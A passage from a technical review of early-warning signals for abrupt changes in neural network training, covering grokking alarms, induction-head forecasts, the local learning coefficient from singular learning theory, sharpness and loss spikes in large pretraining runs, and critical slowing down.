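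Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report false alarms. They record the probability a network assigns to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training examples, and fit a linear model to how those probabilities change over a short window. A large fitting error means training has become irregular. Their alarm fires when the error exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

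On new runs, the alarm fired for four of the five that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, and for six of the twelve that did not. Of all 17 runs, 29 per cent grokked, compared with 40 per cent of those that set off the alarm. A lower threshold fired for all five runs that grokked, but also for 11 of the 12 that did not. On another set of runs, the chosen rule missed every run that grokked. The sample is small, but it shows that an alarm can have a long median lead and still predict grokking poorly.

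*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports the largest test of early-warning signals for grokking. It scored the signals on 466 grokking runs and allowed false alarms on at most 5 per cent of the runs that never generalised. On arithmetic tasks, no signal met that limit. Some failed runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their jump.

On handwritten digits, a combination of signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps. That warning time collapsed when Howe changed the training recipe to control the size of the parameters, because the signals that kept false alarms down depended on parameter size. Thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and digits in either direction. Another spectral measure, which needed no labelled answers, first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up test, it mostly detected the changes Howe had made to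 training, and it also raised alarms on failed runs.

### From small networks to language models

Grokking experiments usually repeat a small dataset many times, often with strong weight decay. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that most language models see each training example only about once, so the usual comparison of training accuracy with test accuracy doesn't work. A low loss on text the model hasn't seen isn't memorisation in the ordinary sense. Different abilities may also generalise at different times, so a model may not generalise in a single jump.

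Researchers have therefore looked for related patterns. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) examines delayed learning of grammar using pairs of sentences that differ in a small detail, where only one sentence is grammatical. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in performance, before it improved quickly. But they conclude that nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking apply to large-scale pretraining. Xu has not tested the commutator defect on models with billions of parameters.

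The best forecasting evidence in language models comes from induction heads. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe's alarm fired when an attention head began to focus on the previous token, which is the first half of the induction mechanism. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the model could copy repeated sequences, and the order of the alarms matched the order of the jumps almost perfectly. The best rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

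Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs. Its predicted interval contained the jump in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the number of steps between the alarm and the jump, so the forecast could not use a fixed number of steps. The alarm consistently came about 84 per cent of the way to the jump, and a rule based on that proportion was correct in all five further runs. Howe's alarm comes much later than Xu's does in a slow run, but it gives a usable estimate of when the jump will come.

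The alarm also needs a check on behaviour. Howe built a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models that could not develop induction. The alarm fired on all ten. It no longer fired on any of them when it required early signs of copying at the same time as the attention signal.

In public checkpoints from three families of real language models, the attention signal again came before the ability to copy. After 1 billion tokens of training, for example, OLMo 2 had the first half of the mechanism but could not yet copy. These checkpoints can't be used to test the forecast itself, because Howe had only one run for each configuration. The developer of a very large model would have the same problem and would also lack spare runs in which the ability never appears.

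## Singular learning theory and the local learning coefficient

Howe's alarm works because researchers already know how induction heads form. For an ability nobody has studied, a developer would need a measurement that responds to many kinds of internal change. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, offers a candidate called the local learning coefficient (LLC). It measures how tightly the data constrain a model's parameters, and researchers can estimate it at any checkpoint without knowing what the model is learning.

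### Many settings, one function

Different parameter settings can make a neural network compute the same function. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight w, squares the result and multiplies that by a second weight v. Doubling w makes the output four times as large, and dividing v by four cancels the change, so a whole curve of settings gives identical outputs. Swapping two units along with their weights also leaves the function unchanged, and if v is zero, w can take any value without affecting the output.

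Classical statistics mostly deals with "regular" models, in which each function has only one parameter setting and every small change to the parameters affects the predictions. A model that breaks either condition is singular. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, point out that familiar results fail for singular models. One such result is that, with enough data, the plausible parameter values form a bell curve around the true ones.

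### Measuring the room to move

Take a model whose parameters are at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all the nearby settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of that minimum. These settings fill some volume of parameter space. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. (In some cases the exact formula also includes a power of the logarithm of 1/ε.)

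A few small cases show how this works:

- If the loss is u² + v², the settings within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1.
- If the loss is (u + v)², only the sum matters, and u can rise freely as long as v falls by the same amount. The settings form a strip whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2). There are two parameters, but λ is only 1/2.
- If the loss is u⁴, with one parameter, the settings form an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

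When ε shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the disc shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the strip by 100 and the interval by 10. When the loss is a sum of such terms, each direction in which it rises as a square adds 1/2 to the LLC, each direction in which it rises as a fourth power adds 1/4, and a direction in which it doesn't change adds nothing. A regular model with d parameters therefore has an LLC of d/2, and a singular one has a lower LLC.

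The LLC does not depend on how steep the loss is. A loss of 100u² has the same LLC as a loss of u², because the interval shrinks at the same rate in both cases. Ordinary measures of curvature give different values for the two losses.

### A switch between two solutions

The LLC matters in Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting instead of choosing one. After n training examples, a setting's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is its average loss per example. A region of parameter space can have a high posterior probability because its settings fit the data well, or because it contains many settings that fit almost as well.

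The free energy F of a region combines the two effects. It is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight, and for large n it is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n,

where L is now the lowest loss in the region. The second term comes from the volume. Only settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss contribute much, and they fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ ln n. The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability.

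Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 60. With 10,000 examples, the free energies are 1,092 for the simple solution and 1,453 for the complex one, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours the simple one. With 100,000 examples, they are 10,115 and 9,691, so the posterior favours the complex one. The free energies are equal when 0.01n = 50 ln n, at about 54,500 examples.

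The switch is abrupt. About 500 examples before the crossing, the simple solution is some 90 times as probable as the complex one, and 500 examples after it the odds are reversed. Nearly all the probability moves from one solution to the other, while the solutions themselves stay the same. Such a jump between two competing states is called a first-order transition.

### From posteriors to gradient descent

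The calculation describes how a posterior changes as the amount of data, n, grows. Developers, however, train models by gradient descent, which moves a single set of parameters step by step and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. Grokking also happens while the training data stay the same, so a change in n cannot explain its timing.

Training is usually linked to the Bayesian posterior through noise. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, so the parameters move partly at random, and under some conditions they behave roughly like samples from a posterior. Cullen and colleagues rely on this approximation but say that a complete theoretical connection is still missing. They use the LLC only to judge which of two solutions would have higher posterior probability, and they attribute the timing of the move between them to the dynamics of training.

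*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests a hypothesis linking free energy to the timing of phase transitions. The hypothesis is based on the Arrhenius law in chemistry, by which reactions become exponentially rarer as the energy barrier rises. The paper also tests how the LLC grows with task difficulty. Across these tests, toy models followed the expected laws in some cases but not in others.

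Abrupt shifts can also be explained without a posterior. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a transition in which a model learns to predict line breaks. The evidence fits an escape from a saddle, a place where the loss is nearly level but curves downwards in a few directions. Gradient descent can linger there and then leave quickly.

Many researchers set aside the question of whether training is Bayesian. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for example, treats the region around each checkpoint as a "local Bayesian model" and uses it to study the network. This approach requires the geometry near a checkpoint to be informative about the model, whether or not training itself is Bayesian.

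### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, and mathematicians know the exact LLC for only a few kinds of network. Even for networks with three layers, an earlier upper bound is sometimes far from the known value, according to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). Researchers therefore use an estimator developed by Edmund Lau and colleagues:

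1. Take a checkpoint with parameters w* and record its loss.
2. Define a probability distribution over nearby settings w, proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The first term favours settings with a low loss. The factor β, usually well below 1, weakens that preference, so statisticians call the distribution "tempered". The other term keeps w close to the checkpoint, with a strength set by γ, which makes the distribution "localised".
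3. Draw settings from this distribution by stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics. At each step, the software moves the parameters slightly to lower the loss on a random batch, pulls them back towards the checkpoint and adds random noise.
4. Average the loss over all the draws, subtract the checkpoint's own loss and multiply by nβ.

The case of a single direction, along which the loss rises as ½hu², shows why this gives the LLC. If we ignore the pull towards the checkpoint, the draws have a variance of 1/(nβh), so their average excess loss is ½h × 1/(nβh), or 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 whatever the value of h, because the draws move less in a steeper direction, which offsets the fact that each movement raises the loss more.

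With the pull included, the direction contributes ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ). This is close to ½ when nβh is much larger than γ and close to zero when it is much smaller. The practical estimate therefore depends on steepness and the choice of β and γ.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which the sampling can fail. The estimate diverges if the steps are too large and never settles if they are too small. If the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak, the draws may drift to settings with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative. The definition of the local learning coefficient also requires the checkpoint to be at a local minimum, which it rarely is. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates throughout training and regard the reason as an open problem.

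### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters, and tracked its LLC over 50,000 training steps. They posted a first version of the paper in 2024, as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, and published the final version in 2025. To divide training into stages, they fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and placed a boundary wherever the curve's slope fell to about zero. They then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

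| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It began to use word position and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Two heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed, and the model made better use of context |
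| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Not identified |

Four more runs with different random seeds also showed the first four stages, although the last stage split in two in three of the five runs. The first version of the paper also used a separate method, which traced the model's outputs through training and looked for distinctive bends in their path. It found bends at about steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to two of the boundaries in the LLC curve.

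The same team trained a model of about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. The LLC rose by 21.4 and then by 149 as the model learned the task. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 it fell by 56.4, while the loss improved by only 0.12. During that period the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many of the weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. The change was therefore much clearer in the LLC than in the average loss.

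Hoogland and Wang work at Timaeus, a research organisation that pursues a programme called developmental interpretability. Researchers in this programme first find the periods of training in which a model's structure changes, then examine what formed in each. Unlike the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues, the LLC does not depend on a finished circuit.

However, the method could miss the formation of a narrow but dangerous skill, because Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to appear as separate stages. The stage boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints and the amount of smoothing. Finally, the theory Hoogland and colleagues started from describes transitions in which the LLC rises, so they can't fully explain the stages in which it falls.

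### The coefficient during grokking

Grokking looks like a natural case for the theory, because a memorising network and a generalising one can have almost the same training loss. The λ ln n term then determines which of them the posterior concentrates around.

Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the LLC of two-layer networks with K hidden units that learn to add modulo p. For a typical generalising solution, the LLC is ½K(3p − 1). Each unit has 3p weights but one fewer degree of freedom, because rescaling its outgoing weights can cancel a change in the scale of its incoming ones. Estimates from trained networks rose linearly with both K and p, consistent with the formula.

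The evidence that grokking leads to a lower LLC comes from training runs. The paper's formulas do not show that generalising solutions are simpler than memorising ones. The paper gives an LLC of at most ½pK for memorising, which is lower than the generalising value, but that formula holds the first layer fixed and so leaves out two-thirds of the weights. The two values are therefore not comparable.

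In 100 runs with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the estimated LLC peaked and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums rose. The researchers calculated it from the training data alone, yet its curve closely resembled that of the loss on unseen data. They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. The trace and the LLC peaked together before the jump in accuracy and fell together during it. They separated only afterwards, when the LLC kept falling to a plateau and the trace began to rise. A developer watching for the jump would have learned much the same from either measure.

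### Single heads and larger models

Researchers have since adapted the LLC to parts of a network. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes a refined version that varies the parameters of one attention head and holds the rest fixed. In small models whose mechanisms were already known, it distinguished heads with different roles. Researchers can also calculate the loss on one kind of text, such as code, to find which parts of the network that text constrains.

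Susceptibilities, a related measurement, show how the sampled behaviour of a model component responds to a small change in the mix of data. *Patterning* (2026) uses them to connect features of the data with structures inside the model. According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have applied this family of methods to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers in reinforcement learning.

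At that size, though, nobody had compared the estimates with an independently identified mechanism, or established how far the sampling could move the parameters before the estimates applied to a different model. Ji and colleagues set out to do both.

### A test against a known mechanism

Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, a model of about a billion parameters, at all 154 of its public checkpoints. The model had to continue strings of nested brackets of four types, where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. By the end of training, it predicted the correct closing bracket in 59.5 per cent of cases. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were often legal continuations.

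They first identified the mechanism without using geometry. They removed the outputs of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 other layers), restored them selectively, and found 26 components that encode the brackets, record which are still open and determine which one to close. Erasing the directions that hold this record reduced accuracy on new strings from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while erasing random directions had almost no effect.

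They then used Fisher information to measure how tightly the task constrained each component. Fisher information is a matrix that describes how quickly a model's predictions change when its parameters move in each direction. It is a form of ordinary curvature, and its trace sums the curvature over all directions. To stay close to the real model, the researchers accepted only small random changes that barely altered its predictions, loss and accuracy.

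When a component's Fisher trace changed between consecutive checkpoints, the effect of removing that component tended to change too. The median partial rank correlation between these changes was 0.51, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. (A rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 to 1.) The correlation was positive for 97 per cent of the components.

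Most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the model. When the researchers replaced each component's own removal effect with the median effect across all components, the correlation was still 0.50. When they used the effect of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. The Fisher trace therefore showed when the importance of components was changing across the model, but was much less useful for identifying which ones were changing.

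The LLC is closer to a count of constrained directions than to a sum of curvatures, so Ji and colleagues also calculated such a count. The count was more specific, with a correlation of 0.40 for a component's own removal effect and 0.13 for the median effect. But it worked mainly for components outside the bracket mechanism, where the correlation was 0.47, compared with only 0.09 for the 26 components inside it. As those 26 components became more important, their influence grew along directions that the task already constrained. A count does not measure this growth, which makes it less useful for seeing a new ability form.

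The study also casts doubt on the standard sampling method. With the usual settings, the draws moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws followed the bell curve that the pull imposes around the checkpoint and contained almost no information about the loss.

The settings that Hoogland and colleagues report point to the same problem. They estimated the LLC by multiplying the average excess loss, the gap between the sampled models' loss and the checkpoint's, by 100/ln 100, or 21.7. Their estimate rose by 57.7 over the five stages, so the gap grew by about 2.7 nats (57.7/21.7). Training had lowered the model's loss by 4.5 nats, so the sampled models were missing much of what the trained model had learned.

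Such estimates may still be informative. In Pythia-1B, the standard estimate tracked the formation of one internal quantity, the distance back to the last unmatched bracket, with a correlation of 0.46, while none of the measurements close to the checkpoint tracked it. However, an estimate from settings far from the checkpoint is not the coefficient the theory defines, and the theory provides little basis for interpreting it.

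The comparison covers one model and one artificial task. The model learned that task gradually, so the comparison doesn't test whether any of these measurements respond to an abrupt shift. At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates and removal ranked the components similarly on the artificial strings, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets.

### What the coefficient adds to curvature

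In theory, the LLC contains information that second derivatives don't. The losses u⁴ + v⁴ and u²v⁴ both have zero curvature in every direction at the origin, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. The LLC also stays the same under a smooth change of coordinates, which can change the curvature without changing the function the model computes.

The best practical evidence comes from the linear-rule model of Hoogland and colleagues. They compared the LLC with two curvature statistics, the trace of the Hessian and its largest eigenvalues, which revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. A few very steep directions dominate such statistics. In a trace, one direction with a curvature of 1,000 outweighs 900 directions with a curvature of 1, while the LLC weights them all equally.

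But researchers can also count directions using curvature alone. Ji and colleagues estimated the full spectrum of Fisher curvatures for every component, not just their sum, and calculated the count from that spectrum. Close to the checkpoint, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, and higher-order terms changed the count by only a few hundredths of a per cent. The LLC estimate therefore added almost no information there beyond the full spectrum.

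The count also did not converge to a definite value. It grew roughly fourfold each time the researchers weighted the loss ten times more heavily relative to the pull, because the model has directions of every steepness and no clear gap between constrained and free ones. Hoogland and colleagues did not compare their LLC curve with such a count, so their result shows that the LLC has an advantage over the trace and the largest eigenvalues but does not establish one over curvature measures in general.

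### Whether it has predicted a transition

None of these studies used the LLC to predict a transition in advance. They set no alarm threshold beforehand and measured no false-alarm rate.

Two results hint that the LLC could give early warning of a shift. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the LLC began to dip at step 6,500, about 2,000 steps before the stage in which induction heads formed. In the grokking runs of Cullen and colleagues, it peaked before accuracy jumped. But a monitor can recognise a peak only after the curve has turned down, and Hoogland and colleagues used the complete curve to locate the boundaries between stages. They also leave open whether changes in the LLC help cause the changes in behaviour or only accompany them.

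The free-energy formula gives the amount of data at which one solution overtakes another, but it is hard to use for forecasting a shift. A developer would need the loss and the LLC of the later solution, which the training run has not found before the shift. The formula also gives the number of examples at which a posterior switches, and a training run may switch much later or not at all.

A fair trial would resemble Howe's work on induction heads, with many runs, some of which never make the transition, and a rule fixed before the test. Until someone carries one out, the LLC is better suited to choosing which saved checkpoints to study more closely. Even that can take a lot of computing time. Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 hours on a data-centre GPU to estimate the LLC across all the checkpoints of their 3-million-parameter model, although a version with fewer draws took about two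 hours per run on Google's TPU chips.

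## Curvature, gradient size and spikes in the loss

Developers of large models already monitor signals that take much less computation than the LLC. At nearly every step of pretraining, they record the loss and a few statistics of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, because an unstable run wastes expensive computing time. Developers can use these records to detect a shift in behaviour only if behaviour depends on the stability of training.

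### The stability limit

Sharpness is the steepest curvature of the loss at the current parameters, and it limits how large a training step can safely be. Take a single parameter x with a loss of ½hx², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hx, so one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

new x = x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x.

Each step multiplies the parameter x by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size and h is the curvature. x approaches the minimum at 0 only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so h must be below 2/η. With a step size of 0.01, the curvature must be below 200. At a curvature of 150 the factor is −0.5, so each step moves x to the other side of the minimum but halves its distance. At 210 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start. In a network with many parameters, the direction with the highest curvature reaches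 the limit first.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that gradient descent on neural networks typically runs at this limit, which they called the edge of stability. At a constant learning rate (the step size η), sharpness usually falls early in training, then climbs to about 2/η and oscillates around that value without the run diverging (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*).

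It would diverge on an exact quadratic, but in a network the curvature in one direction depends on the other parameters. If h depends on a second parameter y, the gradient for y is ½h′(y)x², so once x swings widely, training pushes y strongly in whichever direction lowers h. The curvature drops below the limit, the swings die down, and the sharpness starts to climb again. Damian, Nichani and Lee described this mechanism, self-stabilisation, in 2023. An alarm that fired whenever sharpness reached 2/η would therefore fire in many healthy runs.

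Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. The same analysis applies to the curvature after this rescaling. With momentum at the common setting of 0.9, the limit is about 38/η.

### Measuring curvature in large models

Standard algorithms for measuring sharpness can take hundreds of iterations, and they use second derivatives that fast attention software often can't compute. Most studies have therefore used networks of around 10 million parameters. Kalra and colleagues use a substitute that needs less computation, called critical sharpness. They try the next training update at different step sizes, doubling or halving the size until they have bracketed η_c, the smallest step size that would raise the loss, and then narrow the bracket. Critical sharpness is 2/η_c, and an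 estimate usually takes five or six forward passes.

On public checkpoints of the OLMo-2 7B model, critical sharpness fell rapidly early in training, then rose for the rest of pretraining and through a later stage on curated data. The rise was not a sign of trouble, because the developers were lowering the learning rate throughout, which raises the limit. A monitor would therefore have to compare critical sharpness with the current limit rather than a fixed threshold.

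Critical sharpness, which takes less compute to measure, may also give less warning. It averages the curvature over the directions in which the update points, so it can miss high curvature in a direction where the update is small. In small image classifiers trained on the whole dataset at every step, the true sharpness climbed gradually, while critical sharpness stayed almost flat and then jumped to the limit.

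The early fall in sharpness helps explain why developers "warm up" the learning rate, raising it gradually from near zero. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) cut the warm-up to 16 steps in models of 93 million and 170 million parameters. The loss stalled near the end of the warm-up in every setting, and higher learning rates produced higher spikes. Over most of the range they tested, the best warm-up length was proportional to the peak learning rate. A developer can therefore prevent this kind of instability by planning the schedule, without a detector.

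### Spikes in large training runs

Other spikes in the training loss come much later. Google's engineers saw about 20 while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. According to *COPUS* (2026), each time they returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had set it off. The engineers who trained OPT, an open model from Meta, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

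*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives unusually full records. While the largest model (375 billion parameters) was training, a monitor read the latest 35 minutes of losses every half hour. If ten consecutive losses were all above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2, the software went back to a checkpoint from before the spike. Under a looser rule, it only notified the engineers. Fixed thresholds need retuning whenever the normal loss changes. When the team switched to a new mix of data, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10, above the lower threshold.

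The team later counted a loss as a spike if it exceeded the median of recent losses by more than five times their typical scatter. By this count, the first phase of training had 83 spikes on the path that led to the final model and 184 on branches that the team discarded. Over both phases, the team made 40 rollbacks past the latest checkpoint, the deepest by 4,217 steps.

Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 ten times, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again within a few steps. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes followed. Near step 200,520 the software resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before rolling back further let training continue. The team set no limit on these retries because an engineer can take repeated failure at one step as a sign that the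 checkpoint itself may be bad.

The quantity most often tracked alongside the loss is the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient across all parameters. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on the same group's previous model, tracks it along with spikes and the overall size of the parameters. The gradient norm gives almost no advance warning of a spike. In the 375-billion-parameter run, the odds of a spike nearly doubled when the gradient norm over the previous ten steps was one standard deviation above normal, but readings from 11 to 100 steps before added nothing measurable to the prediction. The K2-Horizon team suspects that even the late rise is part of the spike itself. Spikes began about once every 2,900 steps in the training that led to the final model, so doubled odds still mean a chance of less than one in a thousand at any given step.

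The gradient norm is more useful for limiting damage. Most developers clip large gradients, scaling them down to a maximum size. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a run in which clipping affected only 0.16 per cent of steps once training had settled. A second rule skipped five updates whenever the norm exceeded 5, and only two batches in the whole run triggered it.

### What causes the spikes

Bad data can trigger a spike without being its underlying cause. PaLM's engineers trained on the suspect batches again, starting from other checkpoints, and saw no spikes. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that skipping the triggering batches only postponed the next spike.

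Adam can itself cause loss spikes. When gradients shrink, its running average of squared gradients decays, and it makes larger updates for a given gradient. At a common setting the average keeps 99.9 per cent of its value at each step, so if the gradients almost vanish, it falls to a quarter in about 1,390 steps. Updates for a given gradient are then twice as large, and training is stable only up to half as much curvature. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports this decay before all seven spikes in a small transformer. In a language model with 187 million parameters, the rescaled curvature along the gradient exceeded 2/η as a spike began, and the gradients in some layers had become smaller beforehand, which an alarm set for large gradients would have missed.

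A model's architecture can also affect spikes in the loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters in which a routing mechanism sends each token to a few of many "expert" subnetworks. Loss spikes kept recurring during training, even after rollbacks. The engineers traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. When their software detects a spike, it now rolls training back a short way and temporarily uses slightly older parameters to choose the experts. They also capped the extreme values. Both measures work, but the engineers say they do not fully understand why.

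Chen and colleagues studied a slower failure that they call a time bomb, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then deteriorates permanently. A language model's last layer gives every possible next token a score, and under Adam these scores can drift upwards together. In exact arithmetic this is harmless, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the 16-bit number format that most developers use rounds values between 128 and 256 to whole numbers, which can erase a difference of 0.4 between two scores near 200.

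In models with 28 million parameters, this rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Lower precision made the failure happen sooner, while runs that computed the last layer in 32-bit precision stayed stable. The scores also grew in the 32-bit runs, so an alarm based on their size would have gone off in runs that never failed. The rounding error is therefore a more specific warning signal. However, Chen and colleagues produced these failures with unusually high learning rates and do not know whether the results carry over to larger models under normal conditions.

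### Critical slowing down

The signals described so far are specific to particular mechanisms. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for a more general signal. In critical slowing down, which occurs near some tipping points, the forces that return a system to its usual state weaken, so the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances.

*Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) illustrates it with a simple autoregressive process, in which each value is a fraction a of the previous value plus fresh random noise. The fraction a is also the correlation between successive values, the lag-1 autocorrelation. If the noise has variance σ², the variance V of the process must satisfy V = a²V + σ², so

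V = σ²/(1 − a²).

As a rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the time a disturbance takes to halve increases from one step to between 13 and 14, and the variance increases from 1.33σ² to 10.3σ². Analysts therefore look for variance and autocorrelation that rise together. The slowing also makes the variance harder to estimate, because at a = 0.95 a window of 1,000 observations gives an estimate about as precise as one from 50 independent observations.

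Gradient descent on a quadratic, with noise from random batches, is the same process with a = 1 − ηh. As a direction becomes flat, the curvature h approaches 0 and a approaches 1, which is critical slowing down. At the edge of stability, ηh approaches 2 and a approaches −1. The variance also grows there, but the autocorrelation falls because x flips from side to side. A detector that requires both variance and autocorrelation to rise would therefore miss this instability.

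The method has had successes in its original fields. *Network resilience* (2020) describes an experiment in which a cyanobacteria population declined towards a tipping point. Autocorrelation and variance both rose, and the trend was significant compared with 1,000 simulated datasets containing only measurement noise.

Both indicators have also failed in many cases. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) tested them on a model of cloud cover. Autocorrelation never trended upwards before the tipping point, and variance did so for only one variable. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) reports a negative result in medicine and cites work in which the indicators falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) shows that variance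 and autocorrelation both fall, rather than rise, if the range around a stable state narrows before the switch.

Some of these failures occur because critical slowing down requires a stable state that gradually weakens. *Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression* (2015) examines a case where this doesn't happen, in which a random shock pushes a system out of a state that has not weakened. Conditions may also change too fast for the system to keep up, and *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) warns that the classical indicators may then fail. Training involves both risks, since every batch adds noise and developers change the learning rate and the data on a schedule.

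### Slowing down in neural networks

Researchers have so far used the idea more to explain abrupt shifts than to predict them. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) links the long wait before grokking in a simple classifier to a critical point, near which the loss landscape is almost flat in some directions. In reinforcement learning, *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) reports that the length of a model's solutions to a problem varied most as its accuracy on that problem jumped. A peak in variation that coincides with the jump can confirm it but gives no advance warning.

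The blog post *early warning signals for capabilities during training* proposes a signal meant to come earlier. A new skill affects many examples at once, so their losses should start to fluctuate together before they fall. The method records the model's loss on each of a fixed set of examples at set intervals and calculates how the losses vary together over a sliding window. If a few shared patterns come to dominate the variation, the model may be developing a new skill. The method requires only forward passes. However, a swing along one sharp direction can also move many losses together, so the signal could respond to an optimiser instability in which the model learns nothing. A fair test would have to include runs with such instabilities.

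Xu combined the commutator defect with two other geometric measurements but still could not predict which networks would grok. Xu suggests that local curvature alone may not be enough to predict grokking.

### Stable training and stable behaviour

Many spikes seem to have no lasting effect. In one K2-Horizon case, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued unaffected. Others do lasting harm, as in the two PolyPythias runs whose scores dropped after their losses spiked.

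Behaviour can also change while the loss stays smooth. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, took a 77-million-parameter model at step 2,000 of pre-training, altered its weights by a nominal 10⁻⁵, and trained the original and the altered copy on the same 200 batches. The two models disagreed about the most likely next token in 35.7 per cent of cases and gave different answers to 16.2 per cent of benchmark questions, although their validation loss was nearly identical. On one benchmark, 28 of 200 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56 per cent. The same alteration at step 4,000 changed none of those answers.

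For many predictions, the model's top options were almost equally likely, so a tiny difference could change the answer while barely raising the loss, and improvements on some questions offset declines on others. The effect was much weaker in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, where some 2.3 per cent of predictions changed. Zhou, Yang and colleagues, in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, likewise found that networks respond chaotically to tiny changes early in training and become stable later. These experiments compare two possible continuations of a run, and changed answers do not amount to a new skill or character. But the experiments do show that having the same loss is weak evidence that two models behave alike.

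Training runs restarted from the same checkpoint can behave differently. Some of the K2-Horizon restarts spiked, while others from the same checkpoint did not. Test results for a checkpoint on a branch that is later discarded may therefore not hold for its replacement, even when the two loss curves agree, so the developer should repeat the tests after a deep rollback.

A sensitive internal signal may not show whether a change is for better or worse. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) measures how close an image model's internal representations are to a qualitative change. After the researchers switched to very small batches, this measure changed clearly within 25 batches, while the difference in training loss was still within the noise. The early change was associated with a later improvement in how well the model grouped images.

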